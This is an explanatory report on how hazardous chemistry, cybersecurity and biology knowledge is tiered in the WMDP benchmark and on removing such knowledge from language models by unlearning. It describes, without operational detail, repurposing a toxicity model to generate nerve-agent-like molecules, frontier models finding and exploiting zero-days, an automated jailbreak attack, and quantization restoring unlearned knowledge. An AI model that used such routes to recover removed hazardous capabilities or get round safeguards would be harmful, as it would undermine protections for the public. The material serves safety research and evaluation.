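The WMDP benchmark avoids this problem by sorting chemical knowledge according to what an attacker would use it for. Its chemistry questions cover explosives as well as chemical weapons:

| Category | What it covers | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Basic science of the materials and their properties | 130 |
| Synthesis | Making the compounds | 78 |
| Deployment | Using the finished weapon | 65 |
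| Miscellaneous | Related compounds, and how others might respond to an attack | 42 |
| Sourcing | Obtaining the starting materials | 41 |
| Analysis and verification | Checking that the product is correct and pure | 21 |
| Purification | Removing unwanted material from the product | 20 |
| Bypassing detection | Avoiding the attention of the authorities | 15 |

Li and colleagues assumed that an attacker would usually have to work outside a regulated laboratory, without its suppliers and equipment. This makes some, but not all, of the stages different from ordinary chemistry. A chemist who develops headache tablets also has to obtain ingredients, make a compound, purify it and check the result.

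The hazard can vary widely within one category. A question about synthesis might concern aspirin or a nerve agent, and a question about sourcing might come from a school ordering supplies or from someone trying to hide a purchase. For this reason, the researchers chose proxy questions near the boundary of what they considered sensitive. Two more experts then checked each chemistry question, and the researchers excluded any that seemed too sensitive.

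In the benchmark's terms, this makes the chemistry questions "neighbours" of the most dangerous knowledge. Neighbours may be less closely linked than a precursor and what follows from it. Someone who can't do the first step of a process can't go on to the later ones, but someone who fails a question about one compound can still know about another. The researchers tested only their biology questions to see whether they tracked more sensitive knowledge, using 122 sensitive questions they had withheld for comparison.

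### Why the researchers did not unlearn chemistry

Li and colleagues used the chemistry questions to measure what models knew, but did not try to remove that knowledge because they were unsure whether the reduction in hazard would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. They give little further explanation and report no experiment testing this, so judging their reason requires other evidence.

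Some of that evidence suggests the damage could be large. The researchers also tried unlearning school and university subjects from a model with 7 billion parameters. When they removed law, the model's score on the related subject of jurisprudence fell from 71.3 to 32.4 per cent (guessing would score 25). When they removed physics, its score on school and university mathematics barely changed, from 34.6 to 33.5 per cent. The damage therefore depends partly on how easily a subject can be separated from related ones. Weapons chemistry uses many of the same reactions and methods as the rest of chemistry, so removing it would probably be more like removing law than removing physics.

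About 60 per cent of the chemistry questions are about general knowledge, synthesis, purification or analysis, which are all part of a chemist's normal work. The miscellaneous category includes how people might respond to an attack, which emergency services need to know.

The likely benefit is harder to estimate. The models in the study knew less of the chemistry than of the biology:

| Model | Biology score (%) | Chemistry score (%) |
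|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5 | 44.2 |
| Yi-34B | 76.3 | 54.4 |
| GPT-4 | 81.6 | 59.7 |

If the questions in the two subjects were about equally difficult, there was less chemical knowledge to remove. These models are several generations old, so this may not apply to current ones.

An attacker also needs more than knowledge. The OPCW's advisers explain that illicit production has historically been difficult because it requires practical skill, ingredients and specialised equipment. Unlearning can't make any of these harder to get. But the advisers add that AI tools for planning synthesis can lower the technical barriers, and that automated laboratories may reduce the need for practical skill. If so, the knowledge in a model could matter more in future than it did when the researchers made their decision.

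Their caution was reasonable but inconsistent. They went ahead with unlearning computer security, even though they write that most knowledge in that field can serve both attack and defence. Dual use alone therefore doesn't explain why they treated chemistry differently. They may have expected a smaller benefit in chemistry, but they don't say so.

A more limited option was to apply the Convention's test of peaceful use to stages as well as substances. Honest chemists rarely need to know how to avoid detection or deploy a weapon, so a developer could try to make a model unlearn those two categories, which account for 80 of the 412 questions, and leave synthesis and purification alone.

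Unlearning would not be simple, because deployment depends partly on ordinary properties such as density and solubility, which people also need to know to clean up spills. It would also be difficult to tell whether the unlearning had worked. There are only 15 questions about bypassing detection, so one answer changes the score by almost 7 percentage points.

Measuring the damage would be difficult too. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, from the unsigned newsletter osint4cbrne, argues that existing chemistry tests check whether a model knows dangerous facts or refuses to give them, but not whether it can help an analyst find a hidden weapons programme. If that is right, a developer could remove knowledge that defenders rely on without seeing any change in the scores. Better tests would be useful even to developers who never remove knowledge from their models, especially since some developers set joint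 thresholds for chemical and biological risk.

### How an ordinary tool can give a dangerous result

These methods all sort existing knowledge. But some chemistry software can suggest new molecules, so a harmless tool may produce a hazardous result.

Drug companies use AI to predict whether a possible medicine will be toxic, so they can reject it before anyone takes it. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues at the drug company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had never considered that their software could be misused until a conference on weapons threats invited them to discuss the subject. To prepare, they had the software look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. The software generated 40,000 within hours, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). They included a known nerve agent and new molecules that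 appeared even more toxic. The company did not make any of them.

Toxicity prediction would normally belong in the general tier because it is meant to keep people safe, but in this case it produced a list of possible weapons. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* notes that the exercise closely resembled the company's everyday work.

The predictions did not show that anyone could make, store or use the listed molecules as weapons. Under the Convention's own guidelines, toxicity is considered "as well as other properties" that would make a chemical usable as a weapon. Von Csefalvay (2022) objected in *A different shade of grey* that the world already has plenty of chemical warfare agents, so AI hardly needs to invent more. That is a good reason to doubt that most attackers would bother with new molecules, but it is less reassuring about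 a government that wanted an agent that was not on any schedule and that detectors could not identify.

Removing documents about weapons from a language model would not prevent this kind of misuse, because the drug software did not need them. Removing toxicity prediction would prevent it, but drug developers would lose a way to spot harmful medicines early. The people who ran the exercise suggested instead that such models be offered through a controlled online service, so that the provider can see and limit how people use them. The OPCW's advisers report that some companies now offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis while doing little or nothing to check who their users are.

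## How computer security knowledge is sorted by hazard

The WMDP benchmark sorts computer security knowledge by the stages of an attack, much as it sorts chemistry. Stages are less useful for computer security because defenders carry out many of the same steps as attackers. Governments and AI companies have therefore tried other criteria, such as whether someone is looking for a flaw or using it, and how well protected the target is.

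A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could use to break in or cause damage. An exploit is a program or technique that takes advantage of such a flaw.

### By stage of attack

More than half of the benchmark's questions, 2,225 in all, are about computer security. Li and colleagues divide an attack into four stages:

| Stage | What an attacker does | What the questions cover |
|---|---|---|
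| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | Basic concepts and ways of uncovering information |
| Weaponization and vulnerability discovery | Finds flaws and writes exploits for them | Reading code and raw data, the uses of common security tools, and very simple exploit tasks |
| Exploitation | Launches the exploit to deliver harmful software | Widely used toolkits for this stage |
| Post-exploitation | Keeps control of the system without alerting its owner | Widely used toolkits for this stage |

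The benchmark focuses on the second stage because it is often the hardest. Finding a flaw in a valuable target and writing an exploit for it takes great skill and sometimes years, but once the exploit is packaged in a toolkit, much less skilled people can use it. The researchers also expected language models to be especially helpful at this stage because they can work through large amounts of unstructured material.

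The researchers left out the extra round of checks for the computer security questions because their experts worried less about publishing these than the biology and chemistry questions. That was in 2024, when the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks, according to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

### Why the stage does not settle the hazard

Companies pay penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. A tester may go through all four stages, from gathering information to seeing how much of the network an intruder could control. Yet "penetration testing" was one of the keywords Li and colleagues used for unlearning, although they knew this could harm defenders as much as attackers.

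Attackers and defenders may give a model the same instruction. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes using the model to find flaws so that the software's maintainers could fix them. The instruction essentially amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program," which an attacker could also have typed.

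The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The maintainers have since fixed it, but an attacker who found it first could have used it to crash machines repeatedly.

### Other dividing lines

One alternative is to separate finding a flaw from exploiting it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most worried about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks.

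Outside evidence also suggests that the two abilities can improve at different rates. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

It was harder to tell whether the model was much better at finding flaws. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had also given defenders up to $100 million in credits to look for vulnerabilities, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, which is heavily checked software, and raised four false alarms.

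A developer could therefore allow a model to find flaws but not exploit them. The drawback is that it could not prove a flaw is real by producing a working exploit. Epoch AI attributes the model's generally low rate of false alarms partly to its skill with exploits, and fewer false alarms mean less work for the people who check the reports.

The tiers could also be separated by the value of the target, as in the WMDP figure, which puts attacks on power grids in the most dangerous tier. But this test is hard to apply to shared software. Nearly every major service that handles video relies on a library called FFmpeg, so you can't tell from a question about FFmpeg whether the person is interested in a home video player or a large company.

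Scale matters because an attack that is too laborious for one person may be easy for a thousand copies of a model. Carlini and colleagues ran their search on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000. A filter that checked each request separately could not distinguish the first run from the thousandth. Defenders benefit from scale too, so a large search is not in itself a sign of an attack.

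A penetration test may involve the same technical steps as a break-in, but the system's owner has authorized it. A model can't confirm that authorization from the request alone, so some companies run programmes that vet security professionals.

The last distinction is whether a fix exists. A "zero-day" is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about and so haven't fixed. When Carlini and colleagues published their results, over 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed, so the researchers withheld the details. They published digital fingerprints of some of the withheld documents to let them prove later what they had found. They promised to release those documents once the disclosure process was complete, at most 135 days after reporting each flaw.

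A fix reduces the danger gradually, as people install the update. A fact that belongs in the most dangerous tier when a developer collects training data might therefore belong in a lower one by the time the model is released.

### One request under each line

Suppose a company makes the program that controls a city's tram signals. An employee gives a model the source code and asks it to look for a security flaw and confirm the flaw by crashing a test copy. Nobody has found the flaw before.

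| Dividing line | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of attack | Intermediate | Finding flaws belongs to the second stage |
| Finding or exploiting | Mostly finding | A crash helps to confirm the flaw but doesn't give anyone control of the signals |
| Value of the target | High hazard | Tampering with the signals could injure passengers |
| Scale | Low hazard | The request concerns one program in one city |
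| Authorization | Allowed | The company may test its own product |
| Whether a fix exists | High hazard | Nobody has written one yet |

If a stranger sent the same code and the same request, only the authorization row would change. A developer would probably want the model to help the employee and refuse the stranger, but the other five rows are the same for both.

This is a particular problem for removing knowledge from a model. A developer can sort training documents by stage, and perhaps by whether they describe finding flaws or exploiting them, but not by authorization or scale, which depend on what happens after release.

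### A line drawn too broadly, then narrowed

Governments ran into a similar problem with the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In December 2013 its members added controls on tools for "intrusion software", partly because companies were selling surveillance products to repressive governments. Roughly speaking, intrusion software evades a computer's protections to take data or change how a program runs.

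The controls covered products for creating, operating or delivering intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. They also covered "technology" for developing intrusion software, which could include technical information. Security researchers feared they would need an export licence to send a foreign software maker the details of a flaw and an exploit proving it was real. Many objected when the United States proposed rules in 2015 to implement the controls, and the US government went back to the other members to renegotiate.

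In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". They also narrowed the software wording to focus on tools that command and control intrusion software. The control no longer applied when an engineer reported a vulnerability to a software maker abroad, though the same technical details might need a licence if sold for another purpose.

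The disclosure exemption thus depends on purpose, like the general purpose criterion for chemical weapons, and is no more useful than that criterion to a developer sorting training documents.

Anthropic made a similar correction, but faster, in 2026. When it released its Claude Fable 5 model in June, it said it had chosen to move quickly "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards", according to Security Point Break's *Anthropic puts Mythos on a leash* (2026). The model's filter blocked ordinary users from searching for flaws even in source code, the version of a program that programmers write and read.

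Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes a narrower filter that lets ordinary users search for flaws in source code. The filter still blocks searches in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that companies usually distribute. Anthropic reasons that people with the source code are more likely to be defenders, while attackers often have only the binary.

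A filter can check the form of a file, but not the purpose of the person using it. Form is still an imperfect guide. Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons to examine binaries, and attackers can download open-source code like anyone else.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI sorts whole models by what they can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for computer security:

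| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Remove bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for example by automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Find zero-days of all severity levels and develop working exploits for them in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal |
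| Main concern | Many more attacks of existing kinds | New and unpredictable attacks that could cause a catastrophe |
| When OpenAI requires safeguards | Before release, with security controls during development | During development as well as before release |

A hardened system is one whose owners have made it more difficult to attack. The High and Critical levels combine several of the earlier dividing lines. Scale is central to High, while Critical adds unfixed flaws and better-protected targets. Both also depend on autonomy, or how much the model can do without a person guiding it. Neither level depends on authorization, because a model's abilities are the same whoever uses it.

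The wording leaves room for judgment, especially about what counts as "hardened". In AISI's tests, an early version of Claude Opus 5 took over a simulated company network with weak security in 8 of 10 attempts. It never completed an attack on a similar network with basic defences, although it once reached step 22 of 23. Someone could fairly call the second network "reasonably hardened", but it had no staff responding to the attack, which a real company might have.

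OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. In August it said it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model the company had placed at Critical.

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to find.

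Experts also tested the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and in both it found previously unknown flaws and turned them into working exploits. These results are strong evidence of unusual ability, but weaker evidence that the model can do the same in "many" critical systems, as the definition requires. OpenAI's decision therefore involved some extrapolation.

In the 2025 framework, OpenAI said it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It delayed parts of Astra's development and later concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release, with tighter limits on who could use the most advanced cyber abilities. A Critical rating therefore set how much protection the model needed, without specifying any knowledge to remove.

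### Whether hacking can be separated from coding

Removing hacking ability from a model is much more attractive if the model can still program well afterwards. A common objection is that the two skills are inseparable, since a person who understands code well enough to repair it also understands how it might fail.

Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview supports the objection. Carlini and colleagues say that the company did not explicitly train the model to hack, and that general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy made it better at both hacking and fixing flaws. In one experiment with the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

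The zero-days strengthen the objection. The model could not have memorised flaws that nobody had discovered, so it must have worked them out from the code. A developer could remove every document about known flaws and still leave a model able to find new ones.

Millidge (2026), in *Thoughts on Claude Mythos*, doubts Anthropic's explanation and suspects that the company trained the model specifically on security tasks with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to success. Millidge argues that hacking suits this method because there are many varied tasks and a computer can easily check whether an attempt worked.

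Millidge's suspicion contradicts what Anthropic says, and he offers no direct evidence about how the company trained the model. But the two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because ordinary exercises in finding and fixing bugs could also teach a model to attack software. If Millidge is right, a developer could limit a model's ability to hack by leaving out some training exercises, without removing any documents.

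Anthropic has also tried to separate the skills. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. The model was notably better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the model's documentation, Zvi wrote that Opus 4.7's cyber abilities were similar to Opus 4.6's.

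That is the pattern one would expect if the effort had partly worked. But in the announcement, Anthropic did not explain its method or compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained without it. The coding improvements might instead have been of a kind that didn't help with hacking.

The results for Claude Opus 5 suggest that some parts of hacking are easier to separate than others. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train this model on security tasks either. On many general tests it matches Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and on some it does better. The security results, which Anthropic obtained with its usual safeguards turned off, are more mixed:

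| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source software: share of targets where the model found at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source software: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: complete exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Simulated multi-stage attacks: share completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. This fits the idea that finding flaws is closely tied to programming, while writing exploits depends partly on separate skills. The two sets of skills are far from completely separate, since Opus 5 was much better at exploiting flaws than Opus 4.8. The size of the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 also depends on the test, since AISI found them about equally capable of attacking small, weakly protected company networks.

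In the WMDP experiments, the model that lost its knowledge of introductory computer security kept most of its knowledge of college-level computer science. This suggests that factual knowledge of the two subjects can be separated to some extent. The tests were multiple choice, though, and don't show whether the model could still write secure code or repair a flaw.

On this evidence, it is hard to see how a developer could remove a model's ability to find flaws without also making it worse at reviewing code. Exploit writing is a more promising target for removal. To test this, a developer could train two otherwise identical models, try to reduce hacking ability in only one, and compare them on writing programs, fixing flaws, finding flaws and writing exploits. The attempt would succeed if only the exploit-writing score fell substantially, though penetration testers would still lose a capability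 they use at work.

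## Unlearning the intermediate tier to weaken the most dangerous one

The case for removing the intermediate tier depends on whether doing so also removes the most dangerous knowledge. The WMDP experiments provide some evidence that it does, but later work shows that unlearning doesn't always last.

### The proxy argument

When Li and colleagues wrote their paper, AI companies and governments mostly used private tests for dangerous knowledge, each covering only a few routes to an attack. Outside researchers couldn't use these tests to develop safeguards, and a model that did badly on a few routes might still do well on others. A broad public test would solve both problems, provided it left out the most sensitive knowledge.

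Their alternative has four steps:

1. Experts work out what an attacker would need to know.
2. They write questions about precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge.
3. Developers remove the knowledge that these questions test.
4. A model that has lost this knowledge should also fail at the more dangerous tasks that depend on it.

The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. But good questions don't guarantee that unlearning the intermediate tier will weaken the most dangerous one. The case for expecting this differs depending on whether the intermediate knowledge is a precursor, neighbour or component of the most dangerous knowledge.

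The researchers argue that a model which forgets published work on enhancing pathogens, a precursor to developing new viruses, will also forget much of what it knows about developing them. This makes sense for people, who usually learn the basics first, but a language model can learn an advanced fact directly from a text that states it, so it might retain that fact after forgetting the basics.

Neighbouring pieces of knowledge may not depend on each other, so in their case the argument relies on similarity. A method that disrupts what a model learned from one text may also disrupt what it learned from similar texts.

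Components are different because an attack needs all of them. Suppose forging a concert ticket takes the right paper, the right ink and a working barcode, and a model has an 80 per cent chance of getting each one right. If the chances are independent, its chance of getting all three right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. If unlearning cuts each chance to 20 per cent, the overall chance falls to 0.8 per cent. If it cuts only the barcode chance to 20 per cent, the overall chance falls to about 13 per cent. But if the forger can find out elsewhere how to make the barcode, the overall chance is 64 per cent whether or not the model knows about barcodes.

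Attackers also need materials and equipment. Li and colleagues argue that knowledge still matters, because some of it helps people work around a lack of these and because extra knowledge raises the expected harm even when other obstacles remain. These arguments are reasonable, but they support unlearning only if attackers would struggle to find the same knowledge without the model.

### Two versions of the benchmark

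The researchers revised both the questions and the unlearning method after the first release, so the two versions have different results:

| | First release | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in total | 4,157 | 3,668 |
| Biology questions | 1,520 | 1,273 |
| Computer security questions | 2,225 | 1,987 |
| Chemistry questions | 412 | 408 |
| Unlearning method | CUT | RMU |
| Zephyr-7B on WMDP biology | 65.5% before, 29.3% after | 63.7% before, 31.2% after |
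| Zephyr-7B on virology | 52.4% before, 22.9% after | 52.4% before, 25.9% after |
| Zephyr-7B on college biology | 65.3% before, 64.6% after | 68.1% before, 63.2% after |

Li and colleagues presented the later version at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2024. Zephyr-7B is a language model with about 7 billion parameters. The virology and college biology scores come from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exams that researchers use to measure general knowledge.

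Comparing a "before" score from one version with an "after" score from the other would be a mistake. Even the starting score on college biology differs between the versions, although that exam is separate from WMDP.

CUT was designed to push the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards that of a novice. In further experiments, Li and colleagues found that the direction of the push made no difference. CUT worked because it made the internal activity much larger, so an unlearned model is not really imitating someone who never studied the subject. The researchers therefore replaced CUT with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which pushes in a random direction and works just as well.

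### How RMU works

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be words or parts of words. Each layer of the model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU disrupts the activations for hazardous text in an early layer, so the later layers have difficulty processing them.

It does this by training the model to reduce a total "loss", a number that measures how far the model is from what the developer wants:

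Forget loss = average of ‖new activations − c × u‖² over hazardous text

Retain loss = average of ‖new activations − original activations‖² over ordinary text

Total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here u is a random direction, written as a vector of length 1, that stays fixed throughout training. The number c sets how far to push the activations in that direction. The double bars with the superscript 2 mean the squared distance between two vectors. The forget loss is small when hazardous text produces activations close to a large, meaningless target. The retain loss is small when ordinary text produces nearly the same activations as it did in the original model. The weight α sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss.

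To see how the terms compete, suppose each token has only two activations, the target c × u is (6, 8), and α is 1,200. At the start, a hazardous token has activations (1, 2) and an ordinary token has (3, 1).

| Change to the model | Hazardous token | Forget loss | Ordinary token | Retain loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | 61 | (3, 1) | 0 | 61 |
| Clumsy | (5, 7) | 2 | (3, 1.3) | 0.09 | 110 |
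| Precise | (5, 7) | 2 | (3, 1.1) | 0.01 | 14 |

Both changes disrupt the hazardous token equally, but the imprecise one also disturbs the ordinary token. The large α magnifies that disturbance, which makes the imprecise change worse than no change. Training therefore favours the precise change.

For Zephyr-7B, the researchers set α to 1,200 and c to 6.5. They measured the losses at the seventh layer and changed only the fifth to seventh layers. When they used the method on a larger model, Yi-34B, its activations on hazardous text grew sharply after about 200 training steps, while those on harmless biology and computing texts stayed roughly the same.

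The choice of texts matters as much as the formula. For biology, the hazardous texts were the scientific papers that the experts had used to write the WMDP questions. For computer security, they were passages from the code-sharing site GitHub, which the researchers found by keyword and filtered with another language model. The researchers did not use the test questions for unlearning, because they wanted to remove a whole subject using only a sample of texts about it.

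The ordinary text came from Wikipedia. The researchers had also collected harmless biology papers for this purpose, but RMU worked better with text that was very different from the hazardous text. When the two were similar, the model tended to relearn what it was supposed to lose. However, general Wikipedia articles give the method little information about how to tell hazardous virology from ordinary virology.

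RMU still did much better than three older methods tested on Zephyr-7B. SCRUB, the most effective of the three on biology, reduced the WMDP biology score only to 43.8 per cent, while RMU reduced it to 31.2 per cent. SCRUB also almost destroyed the model's ability to hold a conversation. The model's score on a conversation test fell from 7.33 to 1.43, compared with 7.10 after RMU. Earlier work had found that SCRUB does badly when it lacks most of the relevant training examples, which may partly explain its poor results.

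### What the model loses

The raw scores understate how much a model has forgotten, because guessing alone earns about 25 per cent. A better measure is the share of the above-chance score that disappears:

Share lost = (score before − score after) / (score before − 25)

In the first release's figures, Zephyr-7B lost 89 per cent of its above-chance score on WMDP biology, or (65.5 − 29.3) / (65.5 − 25). On virology it ended below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so by this measure it lost its entire above-chance score. On college biology it lost only 0.7 of 40.3 above-chance points, or about 2 per cent.

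The conference version gives results for three models, all with RMU:

| Share of above-chance score lost | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 84% | 89% | 82% |
| Virology | 97% | All | 63% |
| College biology | 11% | 8% | 2% |
| WMDP computer security | 83% | 84% | 79% |
| Introductory computer security | 50% | 64% | 40% |
| College computer science | 4% | 16% | None |
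| All MMLU subjects together | 3% | 4% | 3% |

A developer who looked only at the average in the bottom row would see almost no damage from unlearning, because virology and computer security are only two of the many subjects averaged. A nurse who asked an ordinary question about how a virus spreads would notice the damage at once.

Li and colleagues expect unlearning to be more useful in biology than in computer security, where most knowledge is dual-use. They argue that some biological knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, is mainly useful for attacks, so a developer can remove it without much harm to defensive work.

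The paper's own results don't show this advantage. In all three models, scores fell more on the virology exam than on the computer security exam. The argument might still hold for a narrower target. Unlearning could probably remove the history of weapons programmes from a model without removing knowledge of how vaccines work, but the researchers unlearned all their biology topics together.

The damage also depends on the method. Removing physics from Zephyr-7B with CUT hardly affected its mathematics score, but removing it with RMU lowered the score from 34.6 to 29.2 per cent. The researchers call this a small variation, which it is in raw points, but the model lost more than half of its original 9.6-point margin above chance. Because that margin was so narrow, a few questions can change the proportion considerably. Removing law had a clearer effect, since RMU took away 74 per cent of the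 model's above-chance score in jurisprudence.

The proxy argument depends on some spread of this kind, because if removing one body of knowledge had no effect on related knowledge, removing the intermediate tier would leave the most dangerous tier intact. But forgetting can also spread towards the general tier. Unlearning biology and computer security left Zephyr-7B's chemistry score unchanged at 45.8 per cent, which suggests that the spread at least stops before reaching more distant subjects.

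### The 122 withheld questions

Li and colleagues tested whether unlearning also removes the most dangerous knowledge by giving Zephyr-7B the 122 withheld biology questions before and after unlearning. Both times, the model scored similarly on the withheld and public questions. They conclude that the benchmark is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

This is the most direct evidence for the proxy argument. It shows that unlearning affected at least some of the more sensitive knowledge as well as the answers to the published questions.

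It is much harder to tell why the score on the withheld questions fell. According to the proxy argument, it should fall because dangerous knowledge depends on the knowledge the researchers removed. But the same experts wrote both sets of questions with the same kinds of attack in mind, and they may have used some of the same papers. If a public question and a withheld question came from the same paper, using RMU to make the model forget that paper would remove both answers, even if neither depended on the other.

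Scores on the ordinary virology exam also fell to about the level of guessing, although nobody chose that exam for its danger. This suggests another explanation, that RMU may disrupt most text that looks like virology, whatever its hazard. In that case, scores on the withheld questions tracked scores on the public ones because both sets covered the same topics.

The reason doesn't matter to a developer who only wants a model to fail on sensitive virology. It matters when the dangerous knowledge doesn't resemble the public questions, which include little about releasing pathogens, for example. If forgetting spreads through dependence, a model that can't design or build a pathogen should also struggle to plan a release. If it spreads through resemblance, the model might keep some of what it knows about release.

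The test was also small. A score of around 30 per cent on 122 questions has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so the true difference between two "similar" scores could be meaningful. The test involved only one model, measured at two points. It covered only biology, so it provides no evidence about the components of a computer attack, where the argument for dependence is different.

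Both sets of questions mostly test recall. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by memorising a fact without understanding it. They think this is especially likely in biology, because many of the questions come from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. Unlearning could therefore remove a memorised detail but leave enough understanding to work out something similar. A model that reasons well might also reconstruct some of the missing knowledge from the general tier, which a recall test wouldn't reveal.

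A more demanding test would use sensitive questions written by people with no connection to WMDP and drawn from papers that weren't used in the unlearning. It would also include harmless questions of equal difficulty on the same topics. If scores fell much further on the sensitive questions than on the harmless ones, this would be good evidence that unlearning targets dangerous knowledge and not just virology. If both fell equally, the method would be removing the topic as a whole. The test should also include planning and troubleshooting tasks, with experts judging the answers in private, because a real attacker wouldn't have four answers to choose from.

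### Whether the knowledge is really gone

A model that fails a test may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have the knowledge but not express it in its answers. Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the right answer from a model's activations. After training on half the questions, the probes did only slightly better than chance on the other half at every layer. This suggests that RMU does more than stop the model from giving an answer it still has.

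The researchers also ran an automated attack designed to get an answer that a model would normally refuse to give. It quickly succeeded with the original Yi-34B, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after more than seven hours. This is encouraging, although they tried only one question in each subject.

Neither test proves that the knowledge is gone. A linear probe can find only simple patterns, and the researchers suggest that RMU may obscure knowledge more than erase it, because it changes only three layers. Later training can restore the knowledge, so the researchers focus on models that developers run on their own servers.

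### What compression can undo

Unlearning can also fail when nobody is trying to undo it. Developers often compress a model so that it needs less memory and costs less to run, usually by quantization, which rounds the model's parameters to a limited set of values. With 4-bit quantization, each parameter is rounded to one of only 16 values.

*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) explains that compression can hide an unlearning update when a parameter's old and new values fall into the same rounding interval. For example, if unlearning changes a parameter from 0.52 to 0.53 and compression rounds to the nearest 0.1, both values become 0.5 and the change disappears. If this happens to enough parameters, the compressed model may behave as though the developer had never applied unlearning.

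*QUAIL* (2026), which proposes a more robust method, gives the rule that a change smaller than half the distance between two levels will disappear. The rule is only approximate, since a change as small as 0.54 to 0.56 survives when the old value rounds to 0.5 and the new one to 0.6.

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, explain why unlearning often makes such small changes. A developer wants to preserve the model's other knowledge, which limits how far the parameters can move. For a common family of unlearning methods, they estimate the largest change per parameter as:

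Largest change = √(2ε / (n × F))

Here ε is how much worse the developer lets the model get on text it should remember, n is the number of parameters that change, and F is the model's average sensitivity to those changes. With ε at 0.02, n at 8.03 billion and F at about 1, the limit is roughly 0.0000022. The narrowest gap between levels in the 4-bit format studied is about 0.00084, some 380 times the limit. Changing fewer parameters lets each one move further, but the developer would have to change fewer than 0.001 per cent of them for the limit to reach that gap.

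Several studies have found that forgotten material can return. According to Sadhu and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues, *Catastrophic failure of LLM unlearning via quantization*, reported that up to 83 per cent of the forgotten knowledge could come back after the model was compressed. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that, on a test using news articles, unlearned models kept about 13 per cent of the original model's knowledge at full precision and about 54 per cent after 4-bit compression.

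Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested seven unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter model and found that 8-bit compression did little harm, while 4-bit compression brought forgotten content back. None of the methods combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to compression. As the researchers adjusted the settings to make the forgetting survive compression, the model's accuracy on knowledge it was supposed to keep eventually collapsed.

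Most of these tests used material such as news articles and biographies, which developers might remove for copyright or privacy reasons. One article may be easier to remove from a model than a whole scientific subject, so the results may not carry over to hazardous knowledge.

### Compression and the WMDP questions

Sadhu and colleagues did test hazardous knowledge. They applied several unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which originally scored 76.3 per cent on WMDP biology and 60.3 per cent on MMLU:

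| Method | WMDP biology after unlearning | WMDP biology after compression | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on the whole model | 26.0% | 31.0% | 23.5% |
| Gradient ascent on three layers | 54.7% | 57.3% | 48.3% |
| NPO | 44.3% | 42.3% | 56.3% |
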